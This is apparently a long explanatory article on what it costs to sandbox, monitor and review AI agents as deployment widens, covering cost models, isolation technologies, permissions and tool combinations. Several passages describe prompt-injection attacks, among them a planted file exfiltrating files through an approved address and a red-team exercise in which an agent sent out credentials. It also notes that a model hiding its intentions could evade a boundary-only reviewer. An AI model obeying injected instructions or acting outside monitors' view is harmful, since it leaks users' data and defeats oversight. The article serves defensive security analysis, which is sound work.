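# How the cost of sandboxing and monitoring AI agents grows as they are deployed more widely

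## What are the costs of containing an agent, and in what ways can they grow?

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools. A tool is any program, service or account through which the agent can read or change something outside itself, such as a command line, a browser or a company database. A chatbot can draft an email, but an agent with an email tool can also send it. Agents can also send the wrong email, delete files that somebody needed, or leak a password to a stranger who planted instructions on a web page. Companies that run agents therefore spend money and effort on limiting mistakes and misconduct, and the amount changes as they use agents more widely.

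Containment here means isolating the agent from what it shouldn't touch, monitoring what it does, and having people review its actions. Some writers use the word more narrowly. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses "containment" only for limits on access and treats human supervision as a separate approach, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring and containment side by side. The wider sense is more useful for studying cost because isolation, monitoring and review can partly replace one another. When Anthropic gave its coding agent, Claude Code, a closed environment that allows writing only inside the project folder and blocks the network by default, permission requests to users fell by 84%. An estimate that counted only the cost of the closed environment would leave out the time users saved by reviewing fewer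 requests.

### One bug fix, from start to finish

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice. The agent reads the bug report, searches the code, edits two files and runs the tests. It does all this inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and credentials it can reach. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works this way by default. According to *Sandbox*, a page of the Codex documentation, the limits also apply to any program the agent starts, such as the version-control tool git or a test runner. Otherwise, the agent could get around them by starting another program.

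Now the tests need a software package that the machine lacks, and the agent has to download it from the internet. The request crosses the edge of the sandbox, so it falls under the approval policy, the rule for when an agent must stop and ask. The simplest policy requires human review, in which a person approves the action before it happens. (Human review also includes a person examining an action after something has flagged it.) A cheaper policy puts a monitor first. A monitor is software, usually another AI model, that reads the agent's actions or reasoning and flags what looks wrong. It clears the ordinary download and passes on only the doubtful cases. Escalation means passing a case from a cheap check to a more expensive one, or to a person.

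*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures from the use of Codex inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to a separate reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The ratios depend on the kind of work and on how the operator configures the sandbox, but they help explain why operators layer their checks, since only three actions in 10,000 needed a person's attention, the most expensive check.

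Coverage is the share of agent activity that is monitored. In the snapshot, the reviewing agent read only the 7.2% of actions that crossed the boundary, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox in ways this reviewer never sees. A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags. For the automatic approval mode of Claude Code, Anthropic puts this at roughly 0.4% of harmless commands, while the monitor misses about 17% of overeager actions.

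How much a miss matters depends on the agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do with the access it has. If the bug-fixing agent can write only to a copy of the code, it can at worst ruin that copy. With access to the live payments database, it could do far more damage, even though its task is the same. Anthropic reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

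### Where the costs fall

The first cost to arise is the engineering work of building the sandbox, choosing which websites the agent may reach, storing credentials safely and connecting the agent's logs to the company's security systems. OpenAI (2026) describes its internal setup for Codex, which includes settings that users cannot override, lists of permitted and blocked internet addresses, rules for individual commands, and an AI triage agent that reads the logs after an alert and passes its analysis to security staff.

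Computing costs recur with every task. The sandbox uses memory and takes time to start, the monitor is itself a model that costs money to run, and the logs take up storage. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) uses the example of a bank whose agents verify new clients. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step and tool use, storing and processing the records would become impractically expensive. The data would also be held by several companies that do not share it.

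Human reviewers also cost money. A flagged decision at the bank needs a reviewer who is skilled at sorting alerts and knows enough about banking to tell a defensible judgment from a discriminatory one. The agent stands idle while that reviewer is busy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that having a "human in the loop" is often impractical, partly because some decisions happen too fast for anyone to step in.

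Containing an agent can prevent it from doing useful work, a cost that appears on no invoice. Monitors block some harmless commands, and companies withhold whole tasks when they cannot contain the agent well enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that oversight can be costly enough to undermine the main reason for using agents, their ability to work on their own.

OpenAI's August 2026 account includes all these costs except reviewers' wages. OpenAI tightened the environments in which it trains and tests models after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's coming Astra model might have critical hacking ability. It reports substantial engineering work, a two-week pause in one kind of training, many workloads still on hold until they meet the new standard, and monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work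 being monitored. These figures come from a laboratory handling its most dangerous models. A firm that uses agents to fix checkout pages should expect the same kinds of costs, but smaller ones.

A shortage of reviewers can lead to delays, lost work or higher wages, depending on how the operator responds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that operators set a maximum load for each reviewer and, when requests exceed it, slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. An operator who tracks only wages may think it is saving money while the queue of requests grows.

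In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that when a person stops approving each step, the work of verification moves to other stages: someone must set the agent's authority before the run, the system must keep evidence during it, and someone must validate the result and repair what went wrong afterwards. They looked for these mechanisms in 63 public papers and documents about agents, and found clear evidence of monitoring traces in 37 but of recovery after a bad action in only 2. Operators may have unpublished repair procedures, but the cost of repair is much harder to estimate from public documents than the cost of monitoring.

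### More agents, more tools, more tasks

Deployment breadth, meaning how widely a company or an economy uses agents, has three dimensions: the number of agents, the number of tools they can use, and the variety of tasks they do. The online shop could run 500 copies of its bug-fixing agent at once, connect a single copy to the payments database, or have that single agent reconcile supplier invoices using the same command line it already has.

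In practice, agents' power to act and the range of fields they work in have not grown at the same pace. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it, or act on the outside world. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of total use, but software development accounts for 90% of downloads. Stein infers use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool. Agents are also spreading to other fields, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers has grown 137-fold since August 2025.

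### Total cost and overhead

The total cost of containment nearly always rises with wider use, since every additional agent needs at least a sandbox. Overhead, the cost of containment divided by the cost of the agents' own work, is a better measure of whether containment is becoming a heavier burden. A firm that spends $20 on containing its agents for every $100 it spends on their work has an overhead of 20%. If the firm then runs ten times as many agents, its containment bill might grow ninefold, but its overhead would fall to 18%.

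Overhead can stay level, and it can rise even if spending on containment stays the same. If containment costs $20 and the cost of the same work falls from $100 to $50, the overhead rises from 20% to 40%. Better design can also reduce overhead. Srikumar and Nguyen cite the example of Anthropic, which cut the computing overhead of one set of safety filters from 23% to about 1%.

### A simple cost model

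Write N for the number of agents. The cost of containing them is then

C(N) = F + N(s + m + h) + I(N)

F is the fixed cost of work such as designing the sandbox and writing the approval policy, and it is the same whether the firm runs ten agents or ten thousand. For each agent, isolation costs s, automated monitoring costs m and human review costs h. I(N) is the cost of watching how agents affect one another. Delay and lost work have no separate term, but the firm can price them and add them to the cost of the check that causes them. For example, the cost of an hour spent waiting for a reviewer belongs in h, and the cost of a monitor blocking a harmless command belongs in m. The formula leaves out the damage from anything containment fails to stop.

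In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) analyse a related problem in the same terms: verifying that a population of agents behaves as its designers intend. Checking N agents separately takes N checks. Two agents that behave well alone may still behave badly together, so there are also N(N − 1)/2 pairs to check, a number that grows roughly with the square of N. They argue that well-designed rules and penalties make the pairwise checks unnecessary, leaving a fixed cost for verifying the rules and a monitoring cost proportional to N.

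Even a few escalations to human review can cost more than everything else combined. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of one case as the number of decisions times the price of an autonomous decision, plus the number of escalated decisions times the extra price of escalating. To use invented figures, if a case has 40 decisions at $0.05 each and an escalated decision costs $3 in total, the case costs $2 with no escalations and $7.90 with two.

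Similarly skilled agents can also need different numbers of escalations. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines operating cost as the cost of running the agent plus the cost of human oversight. It reports tests of 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question about the patient's care. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability with human help, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Review helps only when the agent's answer is wrong, so the amount needed depends on how well the oversight policy can pick out the agent's errors. If each review cost the same, h would be about a third higher for GPT-5.4 than for Sonnet 5.

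More tools and more varied tasks raise every term except N. If the shop's agent gets an email account, engineers must write new rules (F), each sandbox needs another guarded route to the outside (s), the monitor must check for more kinds of misconduct (m), and more actions go to a person for review (h). If the agent starts handling invoices, some reviewers must understand accounting.

This example uses invented numbers to show what happens as N grows. F is $100,000, each agent does $100 of work and costs $20 to isolate, monitor and review, and watching each pair costs another $0.01.

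| Agents | Fixed cost | Per-agent costs | Cost of pairs | Total containment | Agents' work | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100,000 | $2,000 | $50 | $102,050 | $10,000 | 1,020% |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $4,995 | $124,995 | $100,000 | 125% |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $499,950 | $799,950 | $1,000,000 | 80% |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $2,000,000 | $49,999,500 | $52,099,500 | $10,000,000 | 521% |

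The total rises in every row, while the overhead falls steeply and then climbs again. This is because the cost per agent has three parts that change differently as the fleet grows. Each agent's share of the fixed cost, F/N, shrinks. The $20 stays the same. Each agent's share of the pair cost, $0.005 × (N − 1), grows without limit. The overhead is lowest, at about 65%, where the shrinking and growing shares are about equal, which is at roughly 4,500 agents in this example.

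Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change how the overhead grows. If watching pairs costs nothing, because not every pair needs watching, the overhead at 100,000 agents is 21% instead of 521%, and it keeps falling towards 20%. The flat $20 may also be wrong, since it assumes that a firm can always find another reviewer at the same wage. The economics paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents' labour scales like an industrial process and human oversight does not. If reviewers become scarce, h rises with N, and the overhead can start to rise even if watching pairs costs nothing.

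The shape of the cost curve therefore depends on which term dominates, which is an empirical question. With a hundred agents, the fixed cost is much larger than the other terms, so adding more agents will lower the overhead almost regardless of what the monitors cost. With 100,000 agents, the fixed cost is only a dollar per agent, and the result depends on the actual sizes of s, m, h and I(N).

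## What does it cost to run each agent in its own sandbox?

The isolation cost, s, is the easiest term in the formula to measure, because cloud companies publish hourly prices for sandboxes and researchers have benchmarked sandboxes for years. Operators pay mostly for memory. An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model to produce the next step, and its sandbox has to keep the agent's programs and their data in memory while it waits.

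### How the main kinds of isolation work

To read a file or open a network connection, a program sends a request, called a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each kind of isolation puts a barrier somewhere along this path, and the barrier's position largely determines the cost.

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's programs on the ordinary kernel, with added rules that the kernel enforces. Before the online shop's agent runs its tests, the sandbox sets which folders the tests may read or write and which connections they may open, and the kernel refuses everything else. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes such a sandbox for Linux. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, while Docker, the best-known container software, took about 44 times as long to run the same command. The database program Redis, which makes system calls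 constantly, ran as fast inside the sandbox as outside. Rules that name particular websites add more delay because a supervising program has to check each message, but the extra 35 microseconds per round trip is far less than the time a call to a language model takes. The main weakness is that every sandbox on the machine relies on the same kernel, and Wang and Zheng recommend virtual machines for hostile code from many customers.

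A container shares the kernel too, but gives the agent's programs their own file system, process list and network. The file system comes from an image, a package of the software that the task needs. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025), a paper that presents a competing product called Edera, found that a Docker container took 0.57 seconds to start when the image was already on the machine. Otherwise, downloading takes up most of the startup time. *Readie* (2026) found that a sandbox needing three extra software packages took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15.0 seconds of downloading and unpacking. Restoring a sandbox from a snapshot, a saved copy of one that is already prepared, took less than half a second.

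gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the agent's programs and the real one. This second kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. When a test tries to open a file, gVisor intercepts the system call and the Sentry handles it, with help from a separate process if the file lies outside the sandbox. Young, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The True Cost of Containing*, counted 211 system calls that programs could make to the Sentry and only 55 that the Sentry made to the host, which leaves an attacker less to work with. They also found large slowdowns. Compared with an ordinary container, simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long, large downloads 2.8 times as long, and opening and closing an outside file 216 times as long. Importing Python packages usually took two to four times as long.

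Those figures are seven years old. The same tests found much worse delays in ptrace, the mode that gVisor used on machines without hardware support for virtualization. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) describes ptrace's replacement, Systrap, which passes requests through shared memory and turns common system calls into direct jumps. The charts in gVisor's *Performance Guide* mostly show results for ptrace. In the discussion thread *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), Zach Koopmans replied for the project that the guide was about six years old and needed a refresh. The guide's general account is still useful. Pure calculation runs at full speed because gVisor doesn't intercept it, while programs that make many system calls or handle many small files slow down the most.

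Overheads measured in real deployments are lower. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (gVisor, 2021), a post on the project's blog, reports that after tuning, 70% of applications at the Chinese technology company Ant had an overhead below 1%, and another 25% had an overhead below 3%. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes AI agents running on gVisor in healthcare, reports a delay of 2 to 5 milliseconds per new connection and an overhead of 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. Users would hardly notice either delay, because the model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

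A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. Amazon's Firecracker makes lightweight virtual machines, called microVMs, by leaving out most of a normal computer's devices. Amazon Web Services (2019) advertised a start in under 125 milliseconds, a footprint below 5 megabytes, and 150 launches per second on one host. These numbers are old and describe a nearly empty machine. *Goldilocks Isolation* measured 2.4 seconds until a container inside Firecracker had started, against 0.68 seconds for gVisor. The extra kernel does protect agents from other workloads on the same host. When *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran memory-hungry programs side by side, ordinary containers and gVisor slowed down, but Firecracker kept its speed once it had started.

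A full virtual machine simulates a complete computer and can run an unmodified commercial operating system. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's sandbox platform in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. They rate full virtual machines, which the platform offers for tasks that need Android or a graphical display, as its most expensive option, but don't give a measured figure.

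### Why memory sets the limit

DeepSeek trains and tests agents on a platform that, at peak, runs about 380,000 sandboxes at once on roughly 160 servers. The servers can hold this many because about 90% of the sandboxes use, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they requested, so many can share one processor. A typical sandbox lasts about 15 minutes, and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours. Memory is harder to share because each sandbox keeps its memory between bursts of activity. *TideSand* (2026) reports the same pattern in its measurements of agent tasks.

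Huang and colleagues report stable operation with at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. Dividing an average server's memory by these numbers gives about 0.5 gigabytes per container and 2 gigabytes per microVM. This gap suggests that stronger isolation can require several times as much hardware. Some of the gap is probably due to different tasks, since DeepSeek uses microVMs for security work and for agents that operate a desktop.

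Better memory management can reduce this cost. By default, every microVM keeps its own copy of files that the host has already loaded. When DeepSeek let microVMs share one copy, peak memory use fell by 40%. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) separates the memory of the agent's control program from that of each tool it runs. The host can then discard a tool's memory as soon as the tool exits, and move the control program's memory to disk during long waits for the model. On six tasks with three coding agents, this reduced memory use by 34 to 45%, but the agents took 1 to 5% longer.

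### Anthropic's three designs

Running agents in sandboxes has drawbacks beyond the hardware it requires, as the three designs Anthropic uses for its products show. In the chat service claude.ai, Claude runs code in a gVisor container, which is hosted on Anthropic's servers and lasts for one session. The overhead is the time it takes to start the container, and the user doesn't have to judge anything. But Claude cannot reach files on the user's computer or keep a workspace between sessions.

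Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer, inside an operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux). The sandbox adds very little delay, but it depends on a user who understands shell commands to answer the remaining approval prompts. Anthropic considers this reasonable for programmers, who install untrusted software several times a week anyway.

Anthropic did not consider it reasonable to expect users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for general office work, to interpret commands. Cowork therefore uses a full virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected, but this requires the user's computer to boot a second operating system.

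The first version of Cowork also ran the agent loop (the program that calls the model and carries out its instructions) inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, Cowork was unusable, and Claude couldn't help the user find the fault. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks the agent's code can reach. It also moved out the local programs that connect Claude to other software. These were hard to audit and broke when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to work with databases and other processes on the host.

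The virtual machine also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Administrators can collect Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring. A firm that chooses stronger isolation may therefore have to spend more on monitoring, so s and m are not fully independent.

Users can also lose some functions when they run agents in local virtual machines. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 tests on each of five microVM sandboxes for Macs to see what a coding agent could do inside them. Two, including the paper's own, passed 19 tests, and the other three passed 12.

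### A one-hour task at list prices

Anthropic's *Pricing* gives the example of a one-hour coding session in which the agent reads 50,000 tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word) and writes 15,000. With Claude Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, the model costs $0.50 for the session. Claude Fable 5.2 costs twice as much, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, or $1.00. If Anthropic also hosts the agent, it charges another $0.08 per hour of running time.

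An operator can instead rent a container. At the rates in Cloudflare's *Pricing*, a container with 4 gibibytes of memory, 8 gigabytes of disk and half a processor costs 3.6 cents an hour for the memory, 0.2 cents for the disk and up to 3.6 cents for the processor. The total is about 4 cents an hour if the agent keeps the processor only 5% busy, as most agents at DeepSeek do.

| Item | One task | 10,000 tasks |
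|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare container, processor 5% busy | $0.04 | $400 |
| Cloudflare container, processor fully busy | $0.074 | $740 |
| Anthropic's hosting charge | $0.08 | $800 |
| Model: Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.50 | $5,000 |
| Model: Claude Fable 5.2 | $1.00 | $10,000 |

The sandbox therefore adds between 4% and 16% to the model bill. (The table leaves out free allowances, volume discounts and Cloudflare's charges for handling requests.)

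The size of the hosting charge relative to the model bill depends on how many tokens the agent uses, which model it runs on and how much computing it does. If the agent uses ten times as many tokens, which is plausible when it works through a large body of code, hosting falls below 2% of the Opus bill. With the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, the original session costs only $0.125, and hosting adds 64%. Heavy computing also raises the share, since Cloudflare's largest container costs about $0.40 an hour with all four processors busy, nearly as much as the Opus bill for the original session.

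But the rent overstates the cost of isolation, because the agent would need processors, memory and disk to run its tests even without a sandbox. Strictly speaking, s should include only what isolation adds, such as the start-up delay, the duplicated memory and the slower system calls. The whole rent counts only if the firm could otherwise have run the agent on a computer it already owned and wasn't fully using.

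### Is one container per agent too expensive for mass use?

Cloudflare's *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) argues that running each agent in its own sandbox is expensive. A traditional web application can serve many users from one container, whereas each agent serves one user and needs its own environment. According to Cloudflare, this expense is why agents are still mostly coding assistants for engineers who can justify the cost. It estimates that if the more than 100 million knowledge workers in the US used agents, with about 15% active at a time, they would run 24 million simultaneous sessions and need 500,000 to 1 million server CPUs.

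The arithmetic is loose, since 15% of 100 million is 15 million rather than 24 million, but even 24 million sessions look feasible. At DeepSeek's peak density of about 2,400 sandboxes per server, they would fit on roughly 10,000 servers with about 190 processor cores each. Office agents that keep a browser open might well need more memory than DeepSeek's sandboxes, which would mean more servers.

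The cost per user matters more than the number of servers. Suppose an office worker runs an agent for 24 hours a month, which is 15% of a 160-hour working month. At the rates in the table, the sandbox costs $1 to $2 a month and the model, Opus 5.5, costs $12. A firm that can afford the model can probably afford the sandbox too, so for work of this kind the price of sandboxes does not explain why agents have been slow to spread beyond programming.

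Cloudflare sells a lighter alternative, the isolate, which is a closed compartment inside the JavaScript engine that the Chrome browser uses. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Cloudflare's Varda, Pai and Gupta say that an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, while a container needs hundreds of each. The list price is $0.002 for each one-off isolate, plus processor time, which they call "typically negligible" compared with the cost of having a model write the code. At that price, loading 20 isolates in an hour costs $0.04, the same as the mostly idle container above, so the container's cost seems negligible by the same standard. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that security bugs are more common in the JavaScript engine than in the software that runs virtual machines. Cloudflare also says that coding agents need containers, because they have to run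 arbitrary programs.

Cloudflare's argument is stronger for very short tasks done by cheap models. Half a second of start-up matters little in an hour's work, but it is ten times as long as a 50-millisecond calculation. Minimum charges also raise the cost of short tasks. Once a customer has used up its free hours, Anthropic bills at least five minutes each time Claude runs code in a container, which comes to about 0.4 cents. That would buy more than 800 tokens of output from Haiku 4.5. For a free assistant that answers billions of small questions, running one container per request could cost more than running the model.

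### How the bill grows with the number of agents

Isolating ten thousand identical tasks costs about ten thousand times as much as isolating one. The cost per agent falls slightly when agents on the same server share files in memory, as DeepSeek's do. It rises slightly when agents all start at once, because the operator must have enough capacity for the peak. A single job at DeepSeek can request 32,000 sandboxes, and the company rents cloud machines when its own servers are more than 80% full.

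Engineering costs depend much more on what the agents do than on how many there are. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (2026) thinks ready-made sandboxes may be enough for coding agents on a programmer's computer. He thinks an operator testing agents' hacking abilities needs a whole system of defences and will probably have to build its own. Custom parts also need more checking. In Anthropic's products, the established isolation software held up, and the component that failed was a network filter the company had written itself.

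If the engineering costs $100,000, the invented figure from the cost model above, it adds $10 to each of 10,000 one-hour tasks, more than a hundred times Anthropic's hosting charge. The engineering cost per task falls to the level of the hosting charge only at 1.25 million tasks. A small operator therefore spends most of its isolation budget on engineers' time. As the number of tasks grows, the total cost per task falls towards the few cents that the sandbox itself costs.

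## What happens to the cost when agents get more tools and more varied tasks?

The engineering cost per task falls only if many tasks can share the same engineering. An agent that fixes bugs in one code base needs to read the code, write to a few folders, run the tests and download packages from one registry. An engineer can list those needs before the agent starts and reuse the list for every later bug fix. Limiting the agent to that list follows what security engineers call the principle of least privilege, that a program should get only the access its work requires.

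The permissions an agent needs for general office work are much harder to list. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) attribute this to the fact that the user states a goal and the agent chooses the steps as it gathers information. In their example, an assistant has to turn approved records into a report, and it can either process the records itself or send them to an outside service. Sending them discloses the records to another company, so permission to read them doesn't settle whether the agent may use the service. Whoever writes the permissions must decide whether to allow the service without knowing whether the agent will try to use it. Permissions also go out of date, for example when a manager withdraws an approval while a message is still waiting to be sent.

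Permissions cost more per task when the tasks are more varied. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $2,000 to write and test the permissions for one kind of task. For 10,000 bug fixes, that comes to $0.20 each. If the 10,000 tasks are of 1,000 different kinds, the total is $2 million, or $200 per task. Some permissions can be reused across kinds of task, but even if reuse saves three quarters of the work, the cost is still $50 per task. In the cost model, variety raises F and reduces the number of tasks that share each part of it.

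### Writing and testing permissions

A firm can have a language model draft some of the rules that restrict its agents. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), hand-coded rules don't scale to the breadth of real policies. In the paper's system, a language model translates the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the organisation's written policies into formal rules, which software then verifies. On a medical benchmark, these rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier hand-coded ones. The system in *ActGov* (2026) also revises its rules, using records of harmless runs to find rules that are too strict and successful attacks to find missing ones. People write less, but an administrator still has to review the proposed rules before they take effect.

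Testing whether an agent needs each permission is a separate job. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for coding agents. It turns the rules in a code repository into individual permissions, such as reading one file or connecting to one host, and removes them one at a time. Testing p permissions this way takes about p runs per task. Any test that removes permissions one at a time can mislead when either of two permissions is enough. The task still works when one of them is missing, so both look unnecessary, but removing both would break it.

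Another option is to let users write the rules. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four standing rules, on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules.

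The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably reduce the total time once Yan included the time spent setting them. The group with rules also blocked a smaller share of the unrequested actions, by about 20 percentage points, mostly because people approved these actions when asked. Yan expects the rules to save more time over a longer period, since people set them only once. But the "ask" rules would keep producing prompts, which moves much of the cost of deciding from F to h, the cost of human review.

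### How fast the tools are multiplying

Stein's study of 177,436 tools gives some idea of how many tools there are to write rules for. Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. One server usually offers several tools. Stein removed duplicates, entries that no GitHub user had starred, and pages that a language model judged not to be real servers, leaving 19,388 of 73,338 candidate servers. The model then sorted the tools into those that read, reason and act. Fourteen experts checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

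Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, but they make up only 36% of published tools. Stein had download counts for 3,854 of the servers and treated each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that read and one that deletes, each installation adds nine uses for reading and one for acting, even if the agent only ever deletes. The counts also exclude tools that run on a provider's own machines, and Stein warns that the counts may mostly reflect developers trying tools out.

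The number of public tools is a more reliable figure, and it grew about 36-fold in 13 months, from roughly 4,900 in January 2025. AI coding agents had helped write at least 62% of the new servers by February 2026, so the supply of tools now depends less on how fast people can program.

The kind of tool also matters. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any command, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein points out that a tool for transferring cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and a clear risk, whereas a browser can download a file the agent needs or malware. Permission to use a browser therefore rules out few of the risks, so a monitor or a person has to judge individual uses.

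### Do combinations of tools make the cost explode?

Tools that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) gives the example of a product manager who connects an agent to the company's data warehouse, project trackers, email and customer support system for ordinary work. A stranger could then hide instructions in a support message, and the agent might follow them by looking up confidential sales figures and emailing them out. Hiding instructions in text that an agent will read is known as prompt injection.

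A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one. Each new tool forms a pair with every existing tool and doubles the number of subsets.

| | 10 tools | 100 tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 4,950 |
| Sets of three | 120 | 161,700 |
| All subsets | 1,024 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

If each check takes ten minutes, an engineer can check every pair among 10 tools in a working day. Checking every pair among 100 tools takes 825 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

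Checking pairs of tools isn't enough either. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, because an attacker can use the three together to steal the data. If three tools each supply one of these abilities, every pair looks safe. Checking all sets of three among 100 tools would take more than 13 years. Checking every subset would take 40 trillion years, even for a computer that checked a billion per second.

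Engineers can avoid checking every combination of tools separately by writing rules for classes of tool. They can label each tool by whether it reads private data, takes in untrusted text or sends data out. A set of tools has Willison's trifecta if and only if all three labels appear in it, so these labels are enough to check any combination. Each tool requires three yes-or-no answers. If that takes ten minutes per tool, labeling 10 tools takes under two hours and labeling 100 takes about 17 hours.

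Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, a rule of this kind, allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The third is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes to the company's own systems.

So the number of combinations doesn't by itself make agents with many tools unaffordable. The cost of class rules grows roughly in proportion to n, but they are cheap because they are coarse. An email account alone has all three properties, because the messages are private, strangers write some of them, and the agent can send replies. If applied strictly, the rule forbids agents from reading and answering email without supervision, which many firms would want them to do. A browser logged in to the user's accounts has the same problem.

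Labels can also be wrong. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label 120 tools from their descriptions and compared its labels with human labels. A "never" rule based on the model's labels would have failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and would have blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so error rates on ordinary tools may be lower.

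One label may not fit everything a tool does. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a file tool that can both list and delete files. A user who chooses "always allow" because the agent keeps asking to list files has also permitted deletion. Labels then have to apply to individual functions or requests, which outnumber tools. They also need upkeep because, as Anthropic notes, a tool that runs on someone else's server can change after the firm has approved it.

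Limits on the combined effect of a series of permitted actions are even less developed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists such limits among the main unresolved gaps.

### What an approved destination lets through

Network permissions raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can't function without access to api.anthropic.com. An outside report showed how an attacker could exploit this with a file containing hidden instructions and the attacker's own access key. Once the file was in the user's folder, Claude followed the instructions, read other files there and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

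Anthropic used to treat its list of approved addresses as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving an address gives the agent every function it can reach there. The company fixed the flaw by adding a second filter inside the virtual machine, which lets through only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

A list of 20 approved websites with 50 functions each gives an agent access to 1,000 functions, and the websites' owners can add more at any time. Anthropic could write a precise filter for its own service because it knew how the service handles credentials. A firm that wanted the same precision for 20 outside services would have to study each of them.

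Skipping this work also carries risks. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so there was nothing suspicious for the model's own defences to detect. Only limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data would have stopped the theft.

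Logs do little to make up for a permission that is too broad. Companies that use Cowork have to rely on logs because its virtual machine keeps out live security software. Anthropic says that when a poisoned tool result leads an agent to send out data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. Each added tool that can send data creates another route for such leaks. A firm that isolates a widely connected agent therefore needs to inspect tool results while the agent runs, which adds delay.

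### Work the agent can no longer do

A firm can avoid most of these costs by withholding tools, but then it loses the work the agent would have done with them. Finer permissions reduce that loss, though each added setting takes engineering work to build and test. For example, Cowork can let an agent read and write files in a folder but not delete them. Anthropic notes that companies can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that can change it.

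CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, shows how large the loss can be when restrictions are strict. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it separates an agent's plan from the data the agent reads. Suppose the online shop's agent has to find a supplier's latest invoice in the inbox and email the total to the accountant:

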